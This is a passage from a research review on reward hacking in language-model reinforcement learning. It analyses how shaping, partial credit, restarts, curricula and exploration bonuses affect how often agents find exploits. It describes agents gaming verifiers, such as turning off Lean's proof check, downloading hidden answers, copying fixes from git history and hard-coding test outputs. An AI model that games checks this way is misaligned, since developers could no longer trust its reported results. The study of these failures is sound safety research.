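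The 314 runs contained 419 exploit episodes. In 110 of them, the agent entered through one weakness and affected the score through another. These episodes often began when the agent saw protected information or gained control of a trusted file. They often ended when the benchmark read the score from a source the agent controlled, or treated a crash or malformed result as a pass. Control of a trusted file led to a score read from such a source in 24 episodes and to a failure counted as a pass in 21.

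One multi-step exploit involved Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The agent edited the proof's source code to turn on a debugging option that skips Lean's central check, then supplied an invalid proof. The verifier rebuilt the project in an isolated environment, but from the agent's source code, so the option stayed on and the invalid proof earned full reward. The agent needed both steps, because the option does not supply a proof and the ordinary check would have rejected the invalid one.

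In another task, an agent had to match billing records that belonged to the same customer. It found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Another agent solved the task honestly and received the same reward. The exploit also required some ordinary data-processing skill, because submitting the answers in the wrong format would have earned nothing.

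Agents usually began to cheat after a period of legitimate work. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a rollout, and the median first success came at 76%. In a rollout of 77 actions, that would be around actions 46 and 59. Rewarding such a rollout in training would reinforce the honest work as well as the exploit. Some exploits may become more common as the model gets better at the legitimate work that comes before them.

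Long chains help developers in one way, because blocking any action a chain requires stops it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, for each of four types of weakness, moving the verifier to a separate environment would remove the exploit route in 82% to 95% of affected tasks. None of the six isolation measures they examined would stop a benchmark from counting a crash as a pass or accepting work that its tests check too weakly.

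### Copied solutions during training

Exploits with several steps can still be common in training if the steps are routine. Zhang and colleagues built many of their tasks from real software projects, and some environments contained copies of the solution. In one case, a model working on Django, a web framework, used "git show" to retrieve the official fix from the project's history, then edited the target function and checked the result. On feature tasks, models copied finished code from build folders, installed packages and other directories. One model had to repair import errors afterwards. The team found such behaviour in both training and evaluation.

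In one early training run, 12.33% of all feature-task rollouts copied reference code left in the environment, as did 42.84% of the feature-task rollouts that earned a reward. From these two figures, we can compare how often copying and other rollouts earned reward:

(0.4284 / 0.1233) / (0.5716 / 0.8767) ≈ 5.3

Copying was therefore about five times as likely to earn reward as the policy's other behaviour. The 12.33% covers rollouts collected while training was changing the policy, so it may be well above the starting policy's base rate. Programmers often look through a project's history and copy directories, which may explain why the models combined the two actions so readily.

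Honest solutions to the feature tasks were also rare. Zhang and colleagues screened the tasks by having another Qwen model attempt each one eight times. Every attempt failed on 2,559 of the 3,096 tasks (83%). The model may still have been able to solve some of these, because eight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. But if a copied solution appears in a group where the other seven rollouts fail, it receives the full advantage of +1. The team removed the leaked solutions it had identified and protected the test files from changes.

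### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Developers facing tasks that almost no rollout solves may want to reward progress before the final success. The danger is that the policy learns to collect these rewards without finishing the task. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this problem. The developer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state to indicate how promising it is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the additional reward

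F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is simply the change in potential.

Suppose the potential is the share of tests that the current program passes. An agent starts with 20% passing, makes one edit that raises the share to 60% and another that lowers it to 50%, and then submits. If the potential of the final state is zero, the shaping rewards are +0.4, −0.1 and −0.5, which add up to −0.2, the same total the agent would get by submitting immediately. The agent cannot earn more by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test, because each repair only regains the potential lost by the break.

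The same cancellation happens in every rollout. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting potential remains:

total shaping reward = −Φ(s₀)

The same result holds with discounting if the shaping rewards are discounted in the same way as the task rewards. Since every policy starts from the same state s₀, shaping changes all their expected rewards by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

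If an exploit is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy after potential-based shaping. On a typical coding task, an honest solution and an accepted exploit both earn 1, so both are optimal, and shaping cannot make the honest one preferable. The theorem also does not determine which policy training will find first. A potential that rises as the agent approaches a loophole could lead a limited training run to the exploit sooner.

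Another difficulty is that safe shaping has no effect when training compares whole rollouts within a group, as GRPO normally does. All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt and environment, so shaping adds the same constant to each total. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. With a starting potential of 0.2, shaping changes the totals to 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so the advantages are still +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four fail, which is when developers want shaping to help, they all receive −0.2 and the group still produces no update.

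Methods that estimate an advantage for each action can still use potential-based shaping, because the individual rewards differ even though their totals do not. When a method compares whole rollouts, a developer can make the totals differ by leaving out the final subtraction. Each total is then the finished program's potential minus the starting potential, which ranks rollouts by the share of tests they pass at the end. This ordinary partial credit can distinguish one failed rollout from another, but it lacks the theorem's guarantee.

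### Partial credit for code

Consider four programs that pass three, one, none and none of a problem's ten tests. With an all-or-nothing reward, the group produces no update. If the reward is the share of tests passed, GRPO gives the programs these advantages:

| Tests passed | All-or-nothing advantage | Partial-credit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0 | +1.63 |
| 1 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.82 |
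| 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.82 |

The best program receives almost as large a push as the +1.73 that a lone complete success would get in an all-or-nothing group. This push is useful if the program contains part of a correct algorithm. But on a problem where every answer is "yes" or "no", a program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests. If the honest attempts crash, partial credit gives the constant answer the largest push in the group.

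Partial credit can also turn a multi-step exploit into a series of easier ones. Suppose the policy can hard-code the answer to one visible test but rarely writes a program that does this for every test. Under an all-or-nothing reward such as DeepCoder's, hard-coding only some of the answers earns nothing. Under partial credit, hard-coding one answer earns a share of the reward, and each further answer earns more.

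A reward for compiling or following the required format has similar limits. It helps if the policy's programs often fail to compile, but an empty function can compile too. Once every program in a group compiles, they all get the same extra reward. As with a small hidden reward, giving this reward a small weight does not prevent misuse when all other rewards are equal.

The best controlled evidence that partial credit can help comes from question answering. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and compared three rewards under the same training set-up. The first gave credit only for an exact match with a reference answer. The second also gave credit for shared words, so "Obama" would get two-thirds of the full reward if the reference were "Barack Obama".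 The third added a minimum reward of 0.1 for an answer with no matching words if it followed the required format.

| Reward | Average share of exact matches on the test questions |
|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% |
| Exact match only | 27.1% |
| Partial credit | 30.5% |
| Partial credit with a minimum for correct format | 30.7% |

These are averages over three random seeds, using the best version of each model from the first 180 steps. The exact-match reward came last for all three seeds, even though the comparison used exact matches. If the reward made no difference, there would be a 3.7% chance of it coming last every time. Choosing the best versions using the same test questions may have inflated the results. With later steps from the longer runs included, exact match came last for only two of the three seeds.

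Jayadas and colleagues suggest that partial credit helped because it left fewer groups in which every rollout received the same reward. They did not record how much the rewards varied within each group, so they could not test this directly. On questions that required several searches, the model trained on exact matches failed to finish 22.8% of its rollouts, compared with 12.7% for partial credit and 5.0% for partial credit with the minimum. Much of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from learning to give an answer before the rollout reaches its limit.

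Partial credit also made the training reward harder to interpret. For one seed, the version with the minimum had the highest training reward but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training. It was collecting rewards for well-formed wrong answers. Jayadas and colleagues discuss earlier experiments with larger models in which a reward for shared words did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. It is still unclear when partial credit causes this kind of failure.

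A student project at Stanford produced a more extreme failure on code repair. The students trained a very small controller to choose among eight actions, including editing the program, writing a test, running the tests and finishing. A separate coding model, which the students did not train, wrote the code. The controller earned a reward of 1 for finishing with a program that passed the available tests. One version also earned bonuses for actions such as running tests after an edit or writing a test that exposed a bug.

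With the bonuses, the controller solved none of the 29 evaluation problems at the end of any of its five training runs. With only the final reward, the typical pass rate was 74%. In four of the five runs with bonuses, the controller had solved at least 80% of a smaller sample early in training before its performance collapsed. After the collapse, it spent 31% of its actions running tests and only 4% finishing. A controller with a final reward and a penalty for computing costs spent 8% of its actions running tests and 19% finishing.

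The students had already limited the bonus for running tests to the first run after each edit, but this did not prevent the collapse, and several other bonuses were still available. Before small penalties, ten tests that each exposed a bug would have earned at least 1.0 in total, as much as finishing successfully. The result comes from one set of bonuses and a controller with about 7,000 parameters, so it does not show that shaping usually fails. The training method here estimated advantages for individual actions, so potential-based shaping could have influenced the controller's search without creating rewards it could collect indefinitely.

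Another safeguard is to give progress bonuses only when the final tests pass, so that a policy cannot get them by running tests forever. But the bonuses also disappear when every rollout fails, and a policy that uses an exploit to pass the final tests can still get them.

### Restarting from a promising point

Developers can also make a long sequence easier to find by starting some rollouts partway through it, without changing the reward. In the example with three actions at 5%, starting after the first action raises the chance of completing the exploit from 0.0125% to 0.25%. The expected number of successes in 256 rollouts rises from 0.03 to 0.64, and starting after the second action raises it to 12.8.

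Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, use restarts on mathematics problems that no rollout in the group has solved. They split the failed answers into reasoning steps and treat each partial answer, called a prefix, as a possible starting point. They score each prefix by the model's average uncertainty about the next token while writing it, average that score with those of similar prefixes, and choose a prefix with a low result. In a later batch, the model continues from this prefix. The final answer receives a reward as usual, but training changes only the probabilities of the new tokens.

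Let p₀ be the chance of success from the beginning and q(p) the chance after prefix p. If prefixes are drawn from the policy, then

p₀ = average of q(p)

At least one prefix must therefore have a success rate of p₀ or higher. Restarting from a prefix with a higher rate reduces the expected number of attempts needed for one success from 1/p₀ to 1/q(p). But the equation does not identify such a prefix, and restarting from one with a lower rate makes success less likely. In tests on hard problems, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.23 between a prefix's average uncertainty and its success rate, so lower uncertainty was only a modest sign of a better starting point.

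Training only on the continuation can still help with the full task. Suppose the policy learns from restarts after the first action to take the second and third actions almost every time. The policy still takes the first action in only 5% of ordinary rollouts, but nearly all of those now succeed. This gives about 13 rewarded rollouts per step, enough for ordinary training to reinforce the first action too.

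Restarts alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's average single-attempt accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks by only 0.9 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell by 1.2 points, perhaps because the restarts led it to explore fewer approaches. Combining restarts with a reward for novel correct answers raised the two measures by 4.9 and 6.8 points.

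Hu and colleagues did not test code. Restarting a coding agent would also require restoring its files and any running programs, which the earlier text alone does not recreate. Low uncertainty also may not favour prefixes that lead to exploits, because a model may be more confident when it follows a familiar honest approach than when it first considers an unusual loophole.

### Training on smaller tasks first

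A curriculum divides a difficult task into smaller ones or introduces easier tasks before harder ones. If each of the three actions were a separate task with a 5% success rate, 256 rollouts on any one would produce about 13 successes. But each smaller task needs its own verifier, which may have its own loopholes. The model also has to learn to combine the actions when it returns to the full task.

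Zhang and colleagues tested a related approach on their feature tasks, without dividing them into steps. They gave 25% of the rollouts to tasks the model had never solved and 75% to tasks it had solved at least once, favouring those it solved only occasionally. After 25 updates, the model had solved 15 of the previously unsolved tasks at least once under this schedule, compared with 33 when every task was sampled equally often.

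The schedule nevertheless scored higher on a separate benchmark, where its programs passed an average of 42.9% of the tests, compared with 39.8% for equal sampling. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.2 to +8.5 percentage points. Under the schedule, first successes became more frequent later in training, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that practice on partly solved tasks may have helped with the unsolved ones. Equal sampling still found more first successes in every five-update interval, though it also spent more rollouts on the unsolved tasks.

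Such a schedule could amplify an exploit. At the start of the comparison, 537 tasks shared 75% of the rollouts and 2,559 unsolved tasks shared the other 25%, so a task in the smaller group received about 14 times as many rollouts on average. If an agent first passed an unsolved task by copying a leaked solution, the schedule would move that task into the smaller group and give the agent more chances to copy. Developers could prevent this by checking a task's first success before moving it.

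### Shaping rewards towards an exploit

No published study appears to have deliberately rewarded a coding model for partial progress towards a reward hack. Prime Intellect's planted-word experiments come closest, but they rewarded only the word itself, not earlier steps that made it more likely.

A researcher could test this with an exploit in which the agent reads the verifier's code, identifies a flaw and writes a program that uses it. If each action had a 5% chance, the agent would initially earn a temporary reward for reading the code about 13 times in 256 rollouts. If training made the agent read the code every time and the other probabilities stayed the same, the complete exploit would become 20 times as common. The agent might also learn to read the code and stop there, so the researcher would have to check whether the exploit kept becoming more common after the temporary reward ended.

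Such an experiment would show how a model can learn a difficult exploit with help, but not how often the exploit emerges in ordinary training. Restarting from a point after the agent had read the verifier's code would avoid rewarding that action directly, but it would still change the conditions of the search. To estimate how likely the agent is to discover the exploit in ordinary training, a researcher would need a comparison run from the original starting point.

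## Exploration bonuses and diversity sampling

An exploration bonus adds reward for outputs that are new, surprising or rarely tried, so unlike reward shaping, it doesn't require a developer to know roughly which steps lead to a solution. Diversity sampling instead changes which rollouts the policy generates or trains on. Developers use both to keep a model from settling on the first approach that works. Their effect on reward hacking is less clear, because the teams that developed these methods tested them mainly on mathematics, with verifiers that compare a final answer with a known one.

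### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If token v has probability p(v), the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v

With two equally likely tokens, H is 0.69. It falls to 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%, and to zero if one has a probability of 100%.

Reinforcement learning tends to lower the policy's entropy because a rewarded approach becomes more likely, appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. Researchers call a sharp fall in entropy "entropy collapse" and treat it as a sign that the policy has stopped exploring too early. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, observed it when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. Early in training, the model was also more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but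 this gap later disappeared.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found a similar narrowing in how a model reasons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, tested it on hard mathematics problems and used a classifier to label each passage of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning cut the number of passages proposing a tentative idea from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer and the number abandoning an approach from 0.41 to 0.08, while calculation and checking became more common. Some exploits begin with a similar departure from the direct route to a solution, when the model thinks about how the checker works, so this narrowing could make them rarer. That is a guess, because the classifier has no category for such thoughts.

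Entropy collapse can make an exploit less likely or entrench it, depending on when it happens. If the policy settles on honest solutions before it has sampled a rare exploit, it becomes even less likely to sample it. If the policy already produces the exploit often, the collapse removes the honest solutions that might have displaced it.

### Temperature and entropy bonuses

The simplest way to get more varied rollouts is to raise the sampling temperature T. If a token has probability p at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T), so temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and one has a probability of 0.1% at T = 1, its probability rises to about 0.3% at T = 1.2 and to 1% at T = 1.5.

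A higher temperature should help short exploits more than long honest programs. Suppose an exploit's opening has a 0.1% probability and the 50 tokens after it are nearly certain. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 makes the exploit about three times as common. If an honest program has 300 tokens, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, the same change cuts the share of faultless programs from 4.9% to about 0.2%. The drop is smaller for real programs because a model can often recover from an odd token, but each additional token is still another place where the added randomness can break the program.

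An entropy bonus works through the update instead. It adds cH to the quantity that training maximises, where c is a small weight. At a single position, the average effect is the same as adding

c × (−ln p − H)

to the advantage of a sampled token with probability p. Suppose the policy is nearly certain of one token, so that H is close to zero. With c = 0.01, a token with a probability of 0.1% gets an additional advantage of about 0.07, compared with the 3.87 that GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16. With c = 0.1, it gets 0.7, and a token with a probability of one in a million gets 1.4. Most such tokens are nonsense, so a large weight adds far more noise than useful variety.

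In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tried both weights on language models learning simple grid-based games. With c = 0.01, the models that had learned to exploit the reward did so again. With c = 0.1, the models produced incoherent text and their rewards fluctuated at very low values. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that token-level randomness is poorly suited to games where an agent must stick with an alternative plan for many moves.

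Other methods slow the fall in entropy without rewarding randomness directly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compared several of them with their own method, DIVER, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training method | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.7% |
| GRPO with a looser clipping rule | 40.7% |
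| Restrained updates to the tokens that lower entropy most | 41.8% |
| Reward for the best of several answers | 41.5% |
| DIVER | 43.1% |

The looser clipping rule lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% per update, compared with a common limit of 20%. If these limits held exactly, a token that begins an exploit and has a probability of 0.1% would need at least 35 updates to reach 50% under the stricter rule and 26 under the looser one. The looser rule therefore lets rare exploits spread faster, as well as unlikely but correct reasoning.

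### The model's own surprise

An entropy bonus at a given position is the same whichever token the policy picks, so it can't single out a confident mistake. Dai and colleagues therefore based their bonus on the tokens the policy actually wrote. For a rollout of L tokens, they define surprise as the average

B = −(1/L) Σ ln π(token | preceding text)

and add it to the verifier's reward r, up to a cap:

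new reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

They set κ to 3 and α to 1. The weight ω stayed high early in the run and then dropped abruptly. In the accompanying theory, among correct answers, surprising ones gain more probability than familiar ones, and among wrong answers, high-confidence ones lose more than low-confidence ones.

This bonus raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. With ω held constant, the average was 48.2%, the same as without the bonus.

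A rare exploit can have a low B, because B averages over tokens. Suppose an exploit has an opening with a probability of 0.001 and its other tokens are almost certain. The opening adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the sum, so B is 0.17 if the rollout has 40 tokens but 0.03 if it has 200. An honest program of 300 tokens, whose only uncertainty is 30 even choices between two tokens, has a B of 0.07. The honest program would therefore earn a larger bonus than the longer exploit, although the policy writes that exploit in only one of every thousand rollouts. Pages of written reasoning before the program would further reduce the opening's effect on B.

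### Counting what the policy has tried

In simpler reinforcement learning problems, a common bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action and β sets the size of the bonus. This bonus would suit the button-pressing task in which the policy never found red-red-green. After 256 attempts at the same code, that code would get a bonus of β/16, while a new one would get the full β. The policy could learn to stop repeating failed codes even though none of its attempts had opened the lock.

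Counting is harder for long texts because nearly every one is unique. In a preliminary test, Dai and colleagues converted each response into a vector, grouped similar vectors into buckets and counted how often the policy had visited each bucket. Most responses fell into the same few buckets or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between them.

A developer can instead count final outcomes. Maniparambil and colleagues mention work by Song and others that rewards novel outcomes. In mathematics, that could mean giving a larger bonus for a final answer the policy has rarely produced. In code, the closest equivalent may be counting patterns of test results. An honest solution and an exploit that both pass every test would then have the same outcome and receive the same bonus. Running the programs on additional inputs would distinguish them, but the developer could often use those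 same inputs to reject the exploit.

Dai and colleagues also tried an indirect form of counting with PPO, a training method that uses a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. They gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different sample of the data, and gave a bonus where the heads disagreed. They prove that, under simplified assumptions, this disagreement approximates a count-based bonus. Sixteen heads raised the average benchmark score from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two heads made almost no difference.

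Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average the hidden states over all tokens of rollout i to get a vector hᵢ. In reinforcement learning, the rollout's reward is then

r + β hᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ hᵢ, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive number, and the sum covers all rollouts for the same prompt. The bonus is large if a vector points in a direction that few others share. Suppose all vectors have length one, λ is 1, and seven of eight rollouts have the same vector, while the eighth rollout's vector is at right angles to it. Each of the seven gets 1/(1 + 7) = 0.125, and the eighth gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The bonus therefore behaves like a count-based bonus, but it also works for vectors that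 are similar rather than identical.

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model often solves fewer problems than its starting policy when both get many attempts. Tuyls and colleagues report that their bonus prevented this loss.

They also used the measure for diversity sampling. A fixed model wrote a large pool of answers to each problem. The algorithm then repeatedly picked the answer that differed most from those it had already picked, without knowing which were correct, and sent its choices to the verifier. For Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by over 50% compared with random picking, on mathematics and on MBPP+, a set of Python exercises. The model still generated just as much text, so the gain is useful mainly where checking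 an answer takes a lot of resources.

The same procedure might find a rare exploit sooner. If one answer in a pool of 1,000 is an exploit, 16 random picks have a 1.6% chance of including it. Picking for novelty would improve the odds if the exploit differs greatly from legitimate programs, as an empty function does. But averaging over tokens could hide a small exploit. If a model writes an ordinary solution and adds two lines that replace the test function, those lines might contribute only ten of the 1,000 tokens in the average.

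### Bonuses for correct answers only

Many developers pay the bonus only for answers that the verifier accepts, so that the policy cannot earn it with unusual nonsense. In DIVER, the reward for a correct answer is

1 + λ × diversity

and a wrong answer gets 0. One measure of diversity is textual. It compares an answer with every other answer in its group, calculates how many short word sequences they share, and averages the differences. Another is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer in the group.

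Hu and colleagues first tested whether diversity helps by sorting ordinary GRPO rollouts into a more diverse and a less diverse set and training a separate model on each. The model trained on the more diverse set scored 1.8 percentage points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. During training, it also had fewer problems on which every rollout failed.

The DIVER paper presents its bonus as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. But the shaping rewards add up to the diversity of the finished answer, which differs between rollouts from the same prompt. The bonus can therefore change which policy is best, as partial credit can.

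ExTra, the method that restarts failed mathematics problems from a promising point, also includes a novelty bonus for correct answers. It converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar answer among the other rollouts in the group and recent correct answers to the same prompt. The final advantage is

GRPO advantage + γ × (1 − highest similarity)

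for a correct answer, and the ordinary GRPO advantage for a wrong one. Without the restarts, this bonus raised Qwen3-1.7B's average single-attempt accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%.

ExTra adds its bonus after GRPO normalises the rewards, while DIVER adds its bonus before. So in DIVER, when every answer in a group is correct, the bonus weight λ cancels out of the advantage, just as the weight on a small hidden reward does. In ExTra, γ has the same effect whatever the other answers score.

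Maniparambil and colleagues give a bonus for correct answers to which a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning assigns low probability, so answers are compared with a fixed standard instead of the current rollouts. After training on puzzles alone, the model solved 36% of problems on a hard mathematics benchmark at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29% without the bonus. Tentative ideas and changes of approach also returned towards their earlier frequency.

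A bonus of this kind could particularly favor reward hacks. An exploit that the verifier accepts and the starting policy rarely writes meets both conditions for the bonus. A bonus based on the current rollouts shrinks as the exploit becomes common, but this one would persist because the frozen model would assign the exploit a low probability throughout the run.

### Rewarding the best of k samples

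Developers can also encourage variety without measuring it, by training for the expected best reward among k samples. This objective suits users who can check several answers and need only one to be correct. A second answer that succeeds only on the same problems as the first adds nothing to that reward.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, calculate the advantage for this objective as

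A = u − v

where u is the average best reward over all sets of k rollouts that include the rollout in question, and v is the average over all sets of k that leave it out. For a group of eight with k = 4 and rewards of 0 and 1, the formula gives these values:

| Passes in the group | GRPO advantage of each pass | Best-of-4 advantage of each pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
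| 3 | 1.29 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Once five of the eight rollouts pass, any four of the eight must include a pass, so there is nothing left to improve. This formula improved the average share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with an earlier method for the same objective.

The table also suggests that, under a best-of-k objective, an exploit that always passes would get almost no advantage when honest programs pass about half the time, whereas plain GRPO would still give it a substantial one. If nothing else passes, the exploit gets the largest advantage available. A best-of-k objective should therefore concentrate the risk on very hard problems. Even there, the advantage fades to zero once the exploit makes up most of the group, so the exploit is less likely to take over completely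 than under plain GRPO.

### How a policy can exploit the bonus

An exploration bonus gives a policy a new way to increase its reward without solving the task. When Hu and colleagues gave DIVER's bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the policy learned to write extremely long answers, which scored as more diverse. Test accuracy fell severely, and it remained poor even after a length penalty stopped the growth. Giving the bonus only to correct answers worked best.

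DIVER has two further safeguards. It caps the diversity score so that the policy can't keep gaining by making an answer stranger, and it reduces the weight λ during training. Surprise-based bonuses need similar limits. In CDE, the cap of |r|/κ limits the bonus to a third of the size of the verifier's reward when ω is 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a wrong answer's total reward cannot rise above −0.67.

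But even a capped bonus can produce a large advantage, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group of answers. Suppose four answers all fail, three with a surprise of 0.1 and one with 0.3. With ω at 1, their rewards are −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.7. GRPO turns these into advantages of −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last, the same advantage a single correct answer would get if the other three failed. The update would then reinforce a wrong answer just for being surprising, which may help to explain why Dai and colleagues had to reduce the weight during training. If the verifier scores failures 0 instead of −1, their cap is zero and they get no bonus. Plain GRPO treats the two scoring schemes identically, so a developer who adds this bonus could easily overlook the difference.

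The correctness condition also allows superficial variety. A policy could raise DIVER's formula score by adding an irrelevant equation to a correct answer, and in code it could rename variables or add unused functions. Hu and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they compared measures of novelty in ExTra. Counting new four-word sequences gave almost the same single-attempt accuracy as comparing embeddings (51.0% against 52.0%), but the model solved fewer problems in 16 attempts (68.2% against 73.2%). The researchers suggest that new wording often expresses the same reasoning.

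Too large a bonus can reduce accuracy even when only correct answers receive it. ExTra scored best with γ = 1. With γ = 5, its single-attempt accuracy fell to 41.6%, below the 47.1% for plain GRPO.

### One exploit among seven honest solutions

All these safeguards depend on the verifier. If a flawed verifier accepts an exploit, the exploit meets the correctness condition and earns the full reward on which CDE bases its cap. The accuracy results on mathematics do not show whether a bonus makes a model find exploits sooner, so the predictions below are inferences from the formulas.

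Consider a group of eight programs that all pass. Seven are similar honest solutions, and one hard-codes the expected answers.

| Method | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ExTra's novelty bonus | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| DIVER's diversity bonus | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The ExTra figures assume γ = 1 and a similarity to the closest match of 0.95 for each honest solution and 0.60 for the exploit. The single exploit then gets a larger push than the seven honest solutions combined. The DIVER figures hold for any positive λ, assuming that the honest solutions are equally diverse and no score reaches the upper limit. The update then makes the honest solutions less likely, even though all of them are correct.

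The bonus is meant to favor unusual but honest algorithms, but it would give them the same advantages as the exploit because it has no information that could distinguish between them. It also removes the protection that easy problems otherwise give when every solution in a group passes. Such groups can be common, as Nous Research found with its starting policy.

The bonus has less effect on hard problems. If the exploit is the only pass among eight programs, GRPO already gives it an advantage of 2.65, and ExTra's bonus can add at most 1 with its default weight. If nothing passes, bonuses that require a correct answer are zero, so they can't directly help the policy find an exploit it has never written or its first honest solution. But practice at varied solutions on easier problems could make the policy's attempts on hard ones more varied too.

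Bonuses that also reward failures, such as count-based or hidden-state bonuses, can push the policy away from repeated failures on a problem it has never solved. This helps a researcher who wants a rare exploit to surface, because the policy needs no prior success. The drawback is that most unusual failures would probably lead nowhere.

Novelty bonuses could also slow an exploit after it has spread. If seven of eight passing programs use the same exploit and one is legitimate, the legitimate program gets the larger bonus because it is now the novel one. An exploit might therefore appear sooner but displace other solutions less easily. This requires the policy to keep producing legitimate solutions that pass, which is unlikely on the hardest problems. It would not work if the bonus were based on a frozen model that assigns the exploit low probability.

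Developers can also use these measurements to catch reward hacks. The passing program with the highest novelty score is a sensible one to check with a stricter test or a human reviewer, and a developer could withhold its bonus until it passes that check. In the group of eight, the developer would check one program instead of all of them. This could still miss a small exploit inside an otherwise ordinary program, because the exploit hardly changes the novelty score.

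### Exploration when the exploit is easy to find

Çağatan and Zhao came closer to testing how exploration affects reward hacking, though in games rather than code. They adapted *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of small games, so that language models could play them as text. Some of the games have a visible reward, which training uses, and a hidden score that measures what the designer intended. In Boat Race, the agent should travel around a circuit. It earns visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect reward by stepping back and forth over a single tile.

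Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models scored poorly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step back and forth. The 7B and 14B models ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although a model that completed laps could reach a hidden score of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never tried a full lap during training.

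In another game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty that disappears from the visible reward when no supervisor is present. Çağatan and Zhao added a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same unsafe strategy as before. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two did not help. A training method that compared individual moves from the same position, rather than whole games, gave the same result.

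Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to a failure of exploration: the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately and then stopped trying others. This explains why they never completed a lap, but more exploration might not have been enough. When the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training on the game, it earned an average visible reward of 24, barely more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. Even if a smaller model had tried a lap, training would have barely favored it over the exploit. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe path when no supervisor is present, so better exploration should lead to the exploit.

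The games also differ from code in that the exploit, stepping back and forth, is easy to find and completing a lap is hard, whereas a coding model usually writes honest attempts and rarely replaces the test function. Exploration moves a policy away from what it already does, so it may delay an exploit that the policy would otherwise find immediately, as the prompt did in Absent Supervisor, and lead it sooner to one that it hardly ever tries. In both cases, the verifier still determines which behaviour training reinforces.

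Wong, Engels and Nanda's test-overwriting environment would allow a direct test with code, because its exploit has a known base rate and the model learns it within a single short run. A researcher could repeat the run with and without a novelty bonus, using several random seeds, and compare the step at which hacking begins. Separate runs on easy and hard problems would show whether the bonus has the largest effect where nearly every honest solution passes, as the formulas predict.

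## Raising an exploit's probability before training

Researchers who study reward hacking need a model that hacks, and improving the search for exploits is often a slow way to get one. A run needs about three million rollouts for a 95% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit, but only about 300 if the researchers first raise the exploit's probability to 1%. A training step of 256 rollouts then contains two or three exploits on average. Exploration bonuses reduce the number of rollouts needed by much less.

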